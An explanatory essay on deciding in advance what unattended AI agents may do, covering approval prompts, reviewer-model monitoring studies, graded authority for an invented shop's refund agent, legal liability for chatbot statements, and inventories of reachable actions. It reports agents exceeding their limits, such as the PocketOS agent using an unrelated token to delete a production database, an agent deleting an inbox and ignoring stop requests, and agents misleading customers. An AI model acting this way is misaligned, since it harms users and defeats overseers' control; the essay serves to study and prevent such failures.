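# Deciding in advance what an unattended AI agent may do, action by action

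## What changes when nobody is there to approve

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps through software tools to complete a task. Agents have spread furthest in software development. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites developer surveys in which 31% of respondents used agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Most of these agents began as assistants to someone at a keyboard, and their safety arrangements depended on that person being present, because the software paused for approval before consequential steps.

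Some agents now work with nobody at the keyboard. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, research agents run overnight and have code changes ready for review by morning, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic. An unattended run is one execution of an agent during which no person is available to answer its questions. Somebody must therefore decide before the run what the agent may do. How much they have to decide depends on what the person at the keyboard used to do.

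### One attended session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works on a user's files in response to requests in ordinary language. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident, adapted from the company's internal log, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code. Developers usually keep some branches on their own machines (local branches) and others on a server they share with colleagues (remote branches).

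The model can delete a branch only through the harness, the ordinary software around it. The model produces text, some of which consists of tool calls, or structured requests to run a particular tool with particular inputs. The harness passes each call on, refuses it or holds it. If the harness passes the call on, the command runs, the harness returns the output to the model, and the model produces its next call. In this incident the agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match their names and issued a command to delete whatever matched.

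A permission prompt appears when the harness pauses a call and asks the user whether to run it. In the mode that Anthropic's *Permission modes* calls Manual, this happens before most calls that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user reads the command and allows or denies it, and many prompts also include an option to stop asking about commands of that kind. From here on, an approval means a person's consent to one specific proposed action before it takes effect. An action is one attempted change or disclosure, defined by its effect and target as much as by the tool. Deleting a local branch and deleting a remote one use the same tool and nearly the same command, but they are different actions because only the remote deletion can remove a colleague's work.

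Besides runtime approval, products have other ways to restrain an agent, such as standing rules and sealed-off working areas. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) categorizes these mechanisms and finds that only runtime approval pauses the agent and leaves the decision to a human.

### What the approver did

If the harness had shown the delete command in an approval prompt and the developer had read it properly, a single click would have served several purposes.

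The developer would have checked which branches the pattern matches and whether they are local or remote. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about such moments and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 31.8% check the file that a request names, and 25.2% focus on the command or its title.

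The developer would also have known what the request meant, such as whether "old branches" meant only the local ones. An agent can misunderstand a request without exceeding its permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too, without crossing any boundary the interviewee had set. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 51% stepped in because it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. Judging by those answers, developers correct an agent's understanding of the task more often than they catch it doing something dangerous.

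The person approving actions may also know things that are not written down, such as that one customer still runs the version on a branch nobody has touched for a year. Claude Code lets a user attach a note when approving or denying an action, so the prompt is also a chance to tell the agent such facts. Wu and colleagues found that 57% of the developers they surveyed wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, which is when this kind of knowledge matters most.

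A person at an approval prompt can also stop the whole run. Refusing one command blocks less than it seems to. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, saw the agent carry on by another route, and could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Someone who is watching can conclude from one odd command that the approach is wrong and end the run. In the survey, 69.2% of respondents interrupt, redirect or stop agents in this way.

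Finally, the developer took responsibility. If the developer had approved the deletion and it had destroyed a colleague's work, the team would have known who approved it and could have asked why. Without an approver, responsibility falls on whoever configured the agent, who may never have thought about remote branches.

### Stalling and blanket trust

A lesson on coding agents from the tutorial publisher Baeldung examines what happens when nobody is there to approve an agent's actions, such as recording a change locally, publishing it to colleagues, or deleting a file that looks out of date. A person watching the agent can approve or refuse each action as it comes up. Without that person, an agent that reaches an action nobody has decided on either waits for an answer that will not come or goes ahead under blanket trust.

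Waiting for approval is often the safe way to fail, but it can lose a night's work. If an agent stops at 2 a.m. over a command that may have been harmless, its task and everything queued behind it will still be unfinished when the first person arrives at nine. A team that has this happen twice will be tempted to turn off the approval prompts.

Approving every action in advance lets the agent finish the work, but it also removes all of the approver's jobs, for ruinous actions as well as trivial ones. Products differ in what they do when no one can answer an approval request. Some modes of Claude Code, for instance, deny the call. But vendors choose these defaults without knowing the task.

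Many users let agents act without asking permission even while sitting at the keyboard. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic usage study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and grant more freedom as they gain experience. A team that schedules a previously supervised agent to run at night may well carry these settings over without reviewing them.

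Writing rules in advance does not help if the rules put the decision off. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 35 people without software backgrounds to set standing rules for a simulated assistant before its day began. Each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. An "ask" rule works when someone is there to answer, but in an unattended run the agent still stalls.

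### Why "be careful" does not settle it

Telling the agent in one sentence to be careful and avoid anything risky is not enough to cover all of this, as the branch incident shows. Anthropic attributes the misbehaviour in its log to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative the user had not intended. It also describes honest mistakes, in which an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own. An agent that believes the branch is its own can delete it even while being careful.

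In another of Anthropic's incidents, a user typed "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. A general instruction to be careful doesn't settle whether a close match is good enough. A rule about cancelling jobs, decided in advance, would settle it, for example by letting the agent cancel a job only if the user has supplied its identifier.

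A model may also fail to follow an instruction, since the instruction is only text that it reads. Yan's paper opens with a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

No single level of caution suits every action. Respondents to Salerno and colleagues were already deciding action by action: 98.1% were more willing to grant an agent read-only access than other kinds of permission, 69.2% were less willing to let it delete files, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights over a machine. One setting for all of these actions would either stop the agent from reading files or give it administrator rights. Even Yan's four categories turned out to be coarse. The spending category contained both an airport ride that the user had requested and a $25 lounge pass that the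 user had not, so "never" would have blocked the ride and "allow" would have let the agent buy the pass.

### How good the lost check was

Real approvers often do not read every prompt properly, although we have assumed so far that they do. How much is lost when an agent runs unattended depends on how well the approver was checking.

Anthropic published the largest direct measurement in August 2026, while making "auto mode" the default in most Claude Code plans. Auto mode uses a reviewer model, a second AI model that judges a proposed action in place of a human approver. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission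 prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the displayed text had changed.

Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and the reviewer model blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer model blocked | Reviewer model allowed | Total |
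|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that got past the model. Adding a human check like theirs after the model would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts piled up, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, whereas the model's rate stayed flat. This decline, usually called approval fatigue, seems to explain only part of the testers' low refusal rate, because they were already missing about five dangerous commands in six near the start of a session.

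Another part of the explanation may be that prompts show people too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and filesystems, finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts cannot fully explain what happened in Anthropic's experiment either, if the inserted commands were as plainly dangerous as the company describes.

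The experiment has weaknesses. The testers had nothing at stake, and a developer would probably read a command more closely if it targeted her own company's database, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the article announcing and promoting its wider use. The comparison also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the model would have refused, and a reviewer can reach a high catch rate simply by refusing a lot. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that approval fatigue is real and that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. He pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the model, and he asked for more independent confirmation, chiefly of Anthropic's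 separate claims about hidden instructions in the material an agent reads.

Researchers with no product to sell have found the same habit, but they relied on self-reports, which cannot show how often people miss dangers. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among everyone else, which is not a reliable difference. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to say they often approved without close review (70%, against 43% of those who had not). That gap remained after the researchers allowed for how much and how long people had used agents. A third of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about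 requests over time.

Claude Code's usage figures suggest the same thing, but need more careful interpretation. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in its earlier article. That rate alone shows little, because most commands are harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of plans when the agent presents one for approval. This suggests that people engage when they are asked once about a whole approach. The 39% figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans, since a user may reject a plan just because they want the work done differently.

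In Yan's experiment, 34 participants, separate from the group that wrote rules, approved or denied each of the 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked these 59.6% of the time, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. The two figures measure different things. Yan's overreach was mostly mild (30 of the 34 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling), and nothing real was at stake there either. Still, the prompts were few, and each described the action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount. Both features probably helped, although the study did not isolate the effect of either.

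My reading of this evidence would be too strong if it dismissed human judgement altogether.

 

Permission prompts were a weak check on routine commands, so an unattended run loses less protection without them than the word "approval" implies. But none of these studies shows that careful review of a few important decisions is worthless, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Catch rates also don't measure the approver's other jobs, such as knowing what the user meant and answering for the result.

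### Graded authority

Someone must therefore decide before the run what an unattended agent may do, and a single setting for the whole agent is too coarse. Graded authority gives each action its own authority level: forbidden, prepare only, wait for approval, act within limits, or act freely. Limits are bounds on an action's size, target, frequency or running total, and software checks them.

An invented example illustrates each step of the scheme. A support agent for an online shop handles 400 tickets a night with no staff on duty. It has about 60 refunds to issue, averaging $40, and about two requests to close an account and delete its data. If the shop hasn't decided in advance what the agent may do, the agent either leaves about 60 customers waiting until morning for their money or deletes two customers' data without authorization.

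## Why this is a product decision, and who should make it

When a support worker approves a $40 refund, the approval covers only that payment, and the next request is reviewed separately. A standing permission to pay refunds covers every later run and every customer who writes in. At the invented shop's 60 refunds a night, one such permission would cover about 21,900 payments a year, worth $876,000 at $40 each, and whoever grants it will look at very few of them.

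In *What's Keeping Your AI Agents in Line?* (2026), the AI governance manager at Vonage, a communications company, describes this as the point where people stop supervising the work and start supervising the category of work. The permission then shapes the service much as a returns policy does. It determines how long customers wait, which mistakes reach them and what the shop ends up promising them, so it is a product decision even if someone makes it on a settings page.

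### Two versions of the shop's agent

Suppose the shop could run its agent in two ways. One version reads the ticket, checks the order and drafts a refund, which a member of staff pays or rejects in the morning. The other makes the same checks and pays the refund itself. The model and its instructions are otherwise the same. Assume also, using invented figures, that staff start at nine and spend two minutes on each draft, and that the agent gets three refunds in 60 wrong.

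| | Agent drafts refunds | Agent pays refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's wait for a decision | Until 9 to 11 a.m. | A few minutes |
| Staff work | About two hours every morning | Corrections and complaints afterwards |
| Losses on an ordinary night | $120, less whatever staff catch | $120 |
| What the agent can truthfully tell the customer | A person will decide in the morning | The shop has paid the refund |

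The $120 is an ordinary night's loss, and a bad night could cost far more. If customers discover a complaint that always produces a refund and tell each other, the paying agent could make 300 payments before anyone arrives. *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026) mentions a customer service agent that began approving refunds against company policy. With the drafting version, the morning staff would have to notice such a run of refunds to stop it, and people reading 60 similar drafts may check them no better than Anthropic's testers checked their prompts.

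A shop that sells phone cases might reasonably let the agent make payments, while a jeweller might insist that it only draft them. The same model could serve both shops, but they differ in how much a mistake would cost and how much their customers mind waiting. The people who run the shops know more about these things than the people who built the model.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the company Dayos made this kind of choice for its support tickets. Its agent handles the simplest 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without a human engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A user's wait therefore depends on how Dayos classified the request.

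### What the company answers for

An agent that cannot make payments can still make promises. If the drafting version tells a customer "your refund is on its way" before anyone has looked at the draft, the shop has made a promise it may not keep. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two cases in which an agent misled a customer without moving any money. The toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap shut down its agent after the agent confirmed a price increase that was only a typing error in an email. Meta's support assistant gave a Facebook user a case number for an escalation it had never made.

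The best-known ruling on such statements comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. A page the chatbot linked to gave the opposite rule, and the airline refused the claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Christopher Rivers (2024) ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

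The ruling is famous but narrow. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate, but he did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on contract terms without producing them and gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A company with records of careful testing might do better.

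A later Chinese ruling went the other way. In June 2025 a general-purpose AI app invented a university campus and promised the user ¥100,000 if its answer was wrong. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim in January 2026 because the promise did not express the provider's intent. She also reports that the judgment is final. According to Sixth Tone, the court added that the developer had not authorised the system to speak for it. That reasoning would probably help the shop much less, because the shop put its agent on the support desk to speak for it about refunds. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* makes the related point that a customer may have reasonably relied on a chatbot's answer even if the chatbot had no formal authority to waive a fee.

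Both rulings concern words, and there is less case law on agents' actions. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes two suits against OpenAI that followed its agents' intrusions into other organisations' systems, but both are pending. Legislation is clearer. The law firm points out that under an act in force in nearly every US state, a contract made by software can bind a company even if no human reviewed it. California has gone further since 1 January 2026. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, but may still raise other defences, including evidence on causation and foreseeability.

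Under the guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a business is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Breaches of consumer law can lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. One of the guidance's examples is an agent that overlooks a shop's extended returns period when deciding on refunds. The shop can therefore get into legal trouble by wrongly refusing refunds as well as by making promises it cannot keep, so using a very cautious agent does not remove the risk.

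### Security, engineering or management

Many companies would hand the decision to the team that controls access to their systems. That team knows what each credential can reach and what a thief could do with it, dangers that someone thinking only about refund times could easily miss. WorkOS's *Your agent's permission model stops at your home folder* (2026), which promotes the company's own access product, describes an August 2025 breach in which attackers stole an AI chat agent's access tokens and used them to export data from more than 700 organisations. The tokens never expired and allowed everything the chat agent's connection could do.

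Access rules determine whether the agent can use the refund tool, but not whether a customer with a late parcel should get $40. In WorkOS's example, a user asks an agent to clear out stale sales records and it closes 214, of which 12 are still active. Each request is valid, and an access team would see an authorised agent using an authorised tool. WorkOS proposes a fixed rule that a human must approve any refund above a threshold. The security team can apply that rule, but it has no special knowledge of where to set the threshold. It also has a reason to set it low, since people will blame the team for a theft but not for slow refunds.

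Engineers have a different claim to the decision, which is that only their settings bind the agent. *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, a TechRadar opinion article by the chief product and technology officer of the invoicing-software company Basware, argues that an agent's real limits are its permissions. The article calls setting them an engineering decision and complains that too many organisations leave it to default settings. It is right about enforcement, since a refund limit that exists only in a policy document will not stop a payment. But an engineer who sets that limit at $100 has also decided that a customer with a $120 claim will wait until morning, and may not realise it.

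A company that never discusses what its agent may do still makes a decision by leaving the defaults in place, but nobody has compared that decision with the alternatives or agreed to answer for it. If the shop connects its agent to a payment service with a key that can refund any amount, its customers get the same service as if the owner had chosen unlimited refunds. If the software blocks all payments by default, customers wait just as they would if the owner had chosen that. Vendors can also change a default, as Anthropic did with auto mode, and a team that had never chosen a permission mode could then find a reviewer model making decisions that people used to make.

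Managers can model this on how they already delegate to staff. Vonage compares an agent's authority to a human agent's engagement letter, with a spending limit, a route for difficult cases and a way to end the arrangement. It suggests asking whether the company would let a competent employee in their third week do the same thing unsupervised. Chandra, in *As AI gains autonomy, enterprises must retain authority*, adds that a company should judge competence and permission separately. For example, preparing payments well does not entitle an agent to release them.

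This view comes closest to what the shop needs, because it starts with how much the company is willing to delegate and names who is responsible for that decision. The comparison with an employee fails in two ways, though. A new employee learns unwritten limits from colleagues and will usually hesitate over the tenth strange refund of the evening. An agent may apply the same misreading to all 60, and Chandra warns that many individually permissible actions can add up to a loss nobody meant to approve. An employee can also lose their job for breaking the rules, whereas the consequences of an agent's mistake fall entirely on other people.

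An unattended agent's limits determine what customers can get done overnight, when nobody with more authority is available. A clerk's signing limit is mostly an internal matter, because customers rarely care whether it is $50 or $500 as long as somebody nearby can approve more. The person responsible for the service should therefore propose the agent's limits, and security and engineering should decide what is safe and enforceable.

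### Three companies, one tool

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how engineers at three companies use Claude Code. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, featuring customers who like it, so they show which boundaries people chose but provide little evidence of how well those boundaries work.

At Nuro, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. The engineer Kai Zhou lets Claude Code review other people's proposed code changes for him, but checks each review before it goes out. At Gusto, which sells software to smaller businesses, unattended jobs compile daily notes from the company's tools. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer there, switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure, the live systems the service depends on, and checks every tool call by hand. He weighs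 the time he saves against how catastrophic a plausible mistake would be. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, told auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he does not like Claude to act for him when he is communicating with another person.

These boundaries follow from the work each person does, so the shop could not just copy them. Zhou and Magnussen both keep messages to other people under their own control, but a support agent that cannot send messages is useless, so the shop has to decide which ones its agent may send. Kunsman can check each call because he is at his desk, but the shop has nobody to do that overnight. Much of what Vorwerck describes is individual engineers setting rules for their own sessions. That is reasonable when the engineer answers for the result, but the shop's agent makes commitments on behalf of the whole shop.

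### Who proposes, who can refuse and who answers

IMDA suggests that senior leaders define the permitted uses of agents, product teams define the design and requirements, and cybersecurity teams set baseline protections. In one of its case studies, PwC Singapore divides the work further for a system that drafts internal reports. The owner of the use case remains accountable, a risk team advises, the developers build and monitor the controls, and specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it. When an agent pays refunds by itself, no specialist approves each one, so the owner bears more of the responsibility.

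In the shop, the product manager for support should propose the level, since that person hears about both slow refunds and wrong ones. Security, finance and legal should each be able to veto it on stated grounds. Security might object that the agent's payment key can do more than issue refunds, finance that the losses on the worst night would be too high, and legal that customers would lose rights. A veto should only be able to reduce the agent's authority, and whoever uses it should write down how the reduction will hurt customers. Otherwise people can refuse without considering that harm, and the agent will end up drafting everything.

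One named person should answer for the losses. Chandra wants that person to approve the agent's remit, review its performance and be able to withdraw its access. The shop cannot count on the AI provider to accept responsibility. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest providers has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not give an agent permissions beyond their own, so if the named person is a head of support who can approve refunds of up to $500, they should not let the agent refund $1,000.

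Chandra accepts that elaborate controls could cancel out the benefit of automation. A shop with three employees has no legal department, so one person may have to fill several roles. Harmless actions such as looking up an order need only a one-line record, but refunds should have a full one, because in six months someone will ask why the limit is $100. The record below is invented, and a real shop would set the amounts based on its own losses and legal duties.

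| Entry | Refunds by the overnight support agent |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund an order to the payment method the customer used |
| Authority level | Act within limits |
| Limits | $100 per refund, one refund per order, $3,000 in total per night |
| Beyond the limits | The agent drafts the refund and staff decide from 9 a.m. |
| What it may tell customers | "We have refunded you" only after the payment system confirms it; otherwise that a person will decide, with no hint of the outcome |
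| Reason | Most of about 60 customers a night get a decision in minutes, and staff save up to two hours each morning |
| Losses accepted | About $120 on an ordinary night, $3,000 on the worst |
| Proposed by | Product manager for support |
| Vetoes | Finance reduced the nightly total from $5,000, so more customers will wait on busy nights; security required a key that can only issue refunds; legal had no objection |
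| Answers for losses | Head of support, whose own limit is $500 per refund |
| Enforced by | Payment service settings, which the payments engineer maintains |
| Review | After 30 days, then every quarter, and whenever the model, the returns policy or the payment tool changes |

Vonage has noticed that tasks drift into the routine category because they happen often, without anyone deciding that they belong there. The review date guards against this. The shop might start with refunds for late parcels and find a few months later that the agent is also refunding damaged goods, gift cards and delivery charges. The record covers only refunds, so account deletions need their own record. The head of support can withdraw the agent's access at any time but will usually be asleep while it is working, so the $3,000 total has to stop a bad run of payments until morning.

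## List what the agent can do and grade the harm of each action

The shop wrote a record for refunds because paying them is an obvious part of the agent's job. It won't write a record for an action it hasn't noticed the agent can take. So before deciding what to permit, the shop needs to list everything the agent could do and judge how bad a mistake would be in each case.

An agent's intended authority is what its owners want it to do. Its reachable authority is everything it could bring about with its tools, its credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept from it) and anything else it can find while running. An incident in April 2026 shows how much the two can differ.

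### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its live database on Railway, which hosts other companies' software. On Friday 24 April, PocketOS was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, where developers test changes away from real customers.

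Crane, the founder, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into mismatched credentials and chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of stored data. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that authorises software to give a service instructions, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single deletion request, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live production database, and Crane says deleting it took nine seconds.

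The backups disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The data was later recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message dated 27 April in which Crane says Railway's chief executive told him of the recovery.

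In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the request and where the token came from, but not about what Railway's tokens allow. Crane claims that every Railway token carries full powers. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed and that this one covered the whole account, though he concedes that Railway's process made the broad token the easier choice. Railway's guide to authentication partly supports both. An account token reaches everything its owner can, while a project token reaches one environment in one project, but none of the three types in the guide's table is limited to one kind of operation. PocketOS could therefore have used a token that worked in only one environment, but none of these tokens could have been limited to changing domains.

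They also disagree about the backups. Crane claims that Railway stored them in the same volume as the database, so the deletion destroyed both. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and Railway separately keeps off-site copies in case of disasters. He does not say which copy Railway restored. A customer could not have counted on Railway to restore the data. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same kind of request. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

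Crane also published the agent's later explanation, in which it claimed to have guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism cautions that his account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A model's explanation of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. But the deletion belongs in the inventory whatever the cause, because the token allowed it.

PocketOS intended the agent to work on staging and the token to manage domains. Once the agent found the token, it could reach the company's whole Railway account. Neither a list of the agent's official tools nor a list of tokens and their intended purposes would have shown this.

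### Making the inventory

The easiest place to start is the agent's tools, because the team chose them and can list them in a few minutes. Suppose the shop's agent has five: look up an order, reply to a ticket, issue a refund, change a delivery address and close an account. The team then needs to list what each tool could do and what it could affect. For example, the reply tool can send a tracking number, promise money or reveal somebody else's address.

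*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for writing the entries. It lists 599 outcomes an agent might cause on a computer system and defines each by its result, whatever tool produced it. For example, a deployment counts only if the running application changes, and replacing a credential counts only if the new one works and the old one has stopped working. For the shop, "this customer's account and data no longer exist" is a better entry than "uses the account tool", because it also covers an agent that deletes the same data through the database.

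Splitting entries could go on forever without a rule for stopping. A sensible rule is to split an entry only when a mistake would be much worse in some of the cases it covers than in others. A $30 refund and a $3,000 refund need separate entries, but refunds for late parcels and lost parcels can share one if the amounts are similar.

Some tools are too general to be split into separate actions by reading their descriptions. A shell, which runs typed commands on a computer, can edit files, install programs, query databases and contact other services. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, could bring about 552 of the 599 outcomes in its ordinary modes and 76 in its Plan mode, which removes the shell. OpenCode, another coding agent, has a Plan mode that blocks the usual file-editing tool but leaves the shell in place. In that mode it could bring about the same 537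 outcomes as in its ordinary Build mode. Removing "edit files" from the list of what OpenCode can do in Plan mode would have been a mistake, because it could still edit them through the shell.

A database connection can be just as broad. Programs usually connect with a line of text containing the database's address and a password. In *Railway's security incident*, Datta (2026) warns that anyone with this line for Prisma Postgres, a database service, can read and change the entire database, and that customers cannot limit it to certain tables or to reading. If the shop's lookup tool used such a connection and let the agent write its own queries, the agent could delete every order when it only needed one order's delivery date.

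General web requests need the same treatment. An agent might use them to fetch a courier's tracking page, but the PocketOS deletion was also a web request. Any service that accepts instructions over the web belongs on the list if the agent can find a key for it. Railway offers a command-line tool that searches everything its API can do and then runs the chosen operation. This one tool could add hundreds of actions to the list, though whoever compiles the list can use the tool's search to find them.

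Reading belongs on the list, though people tend to leave it off because it changes nothing. An agent that can read and also send messages can disclose what it has read. Someone could write to the shop pretending to be a customer, ask where "my order" is going and receive a stranger's home address. Even fetching a web page can send data out, since the address the agent requests may contain information that whoever runs the site can see.

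Disclosure is also very hard to repair. Datta was writing after Railway announced on 21 October that an intruder may have read customers' stored passwords and keys. Customers could replace those credentials so that the old ones stopped working, but this would not retrieve anything an intruder had already copied. If a customer's home address leaks, the shop cannot replace it as it could a password.

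After listing the agent's tools, the team should list the credentials the agent could find, searching everywhere it can look, including configuration files and saved logins. The team should then check with the service that issued each credential what it permits. Staff permissions are a poor guide to this. For example, Railway's *Access groups* describes a setting that hides projects from employees who should not see them, but the setting does not change what an existing workspace token can reach.

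An agent labelled read-only can still change things. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a reviewer model that runs under a read-only profile. Chen and colleagues found that this reviewer could bring about 134 of the outcomes by itself. Most involved only reading, but 27 changed something, such as cancelling unsaved changes in a database over a connection that was already open. The profile restricted only the reviewer's access to files.

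If the agent can start other agents, its inventory should also include what those agents can do. OpenCode has a helper called Explore for looking through code, but Chen and colleagues found that it could bring about all 537 outcomes without help from another agent or a person.

The list should mark each action as intended or merely reachable, and it will probably still be incomplete. Chen and colleagues treat their counts as minimums because any route they missed could only add to what an agent can do. A small shop can reduce the gaps by using their seven themes as a checklist: files, running programs, networks and services, identities and access, software releases, data systems, and business records. Removing credentials the agent does not need is part of enforcement, but the shop has to find them first.

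### Approval settings do not shorten the list

Choosing a cautious mode may not spare a team much of this work, because AuthorityLens gives a reason to doubt that a cautious agent can do less. Besides listing outcomes, Chen and colleagues worked out the smallest group that could bring about each one, which might be the agent alone or the agent together with a person who approves the action. They did this for 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, using the products' source code and experiments on simulated systems.

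Codex has three modes. "Ask for approval" sends certain actions to the user for approval, "Approve for me" sends them to the reviewer model, and "Full Access" sends them to neither.

| Codex mode | Agent alone | Agent and a reviewer | Not possible | Average number who must take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | 318 | 279, with the user | 2 | 1.47 |
| Approve for me | 318 | 279, with the reviewer model | 2 | 1.47 |
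| Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Each mode's average covers only the outcomes possible in that mode. In the first two modes, 318 outcomes need one participant and 279 need two, which gives (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) ÷ 597, or about 1.47. Full Access makes only two more outcomes possible, but the 279 outcomes that needed two participants now need only one.

The first two modes differ much more in an unattended run than they appear to in the table. With nobody there to approve anything, an agent in "Ask for approval" can complete only the 318 outcomes it can bring about alone, while an agent in "Approve for me" can also complete the other 279 whenever the reviewer model agrees. A team that moves a job from the first mode to the second so that it can run overnight is therefore letting the reviewer model, rather than a person, decide about 279 kinds of outcome, and those outcomes should all be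 in the inventory already.

The researchers supplied the approvals themselves, so these numbers describe what could happen if a reviewer approved, not how often a real reviewer would. They also apply to particular versions of the software. Every outcome has equal weight, so reading a harmless file counts as much as destroying a database. The team has to grade the harm of each action to distinguish between them.

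### Four questions for a harm grade

A harm grade rates how bad it would be if the agent got an action wrong. It depends on whether anyone can undo the action, how many people or systems it affects, how soon someone would notice a mistake, and whether people outside the organisation see it.

It is more useful to record who can reverse an action, and by when, than to mark it as reversible or not. Railway, for example, now keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours before destroying it. According to an automated reply to shawn-gay (2026) in *Postgres DB Recovery*, the restoration link goes to the account's email address, so someone has to receive that email and act on it within two days. In July, prabhuthedev03 (2026) reported in *Restore deleted PostgreSQL volume within 48-hour window* that no email had arrived about 15 minutes after a deletion. The email may have been late, but a recovery that depends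 on one email is less certain than "reversible" implies.

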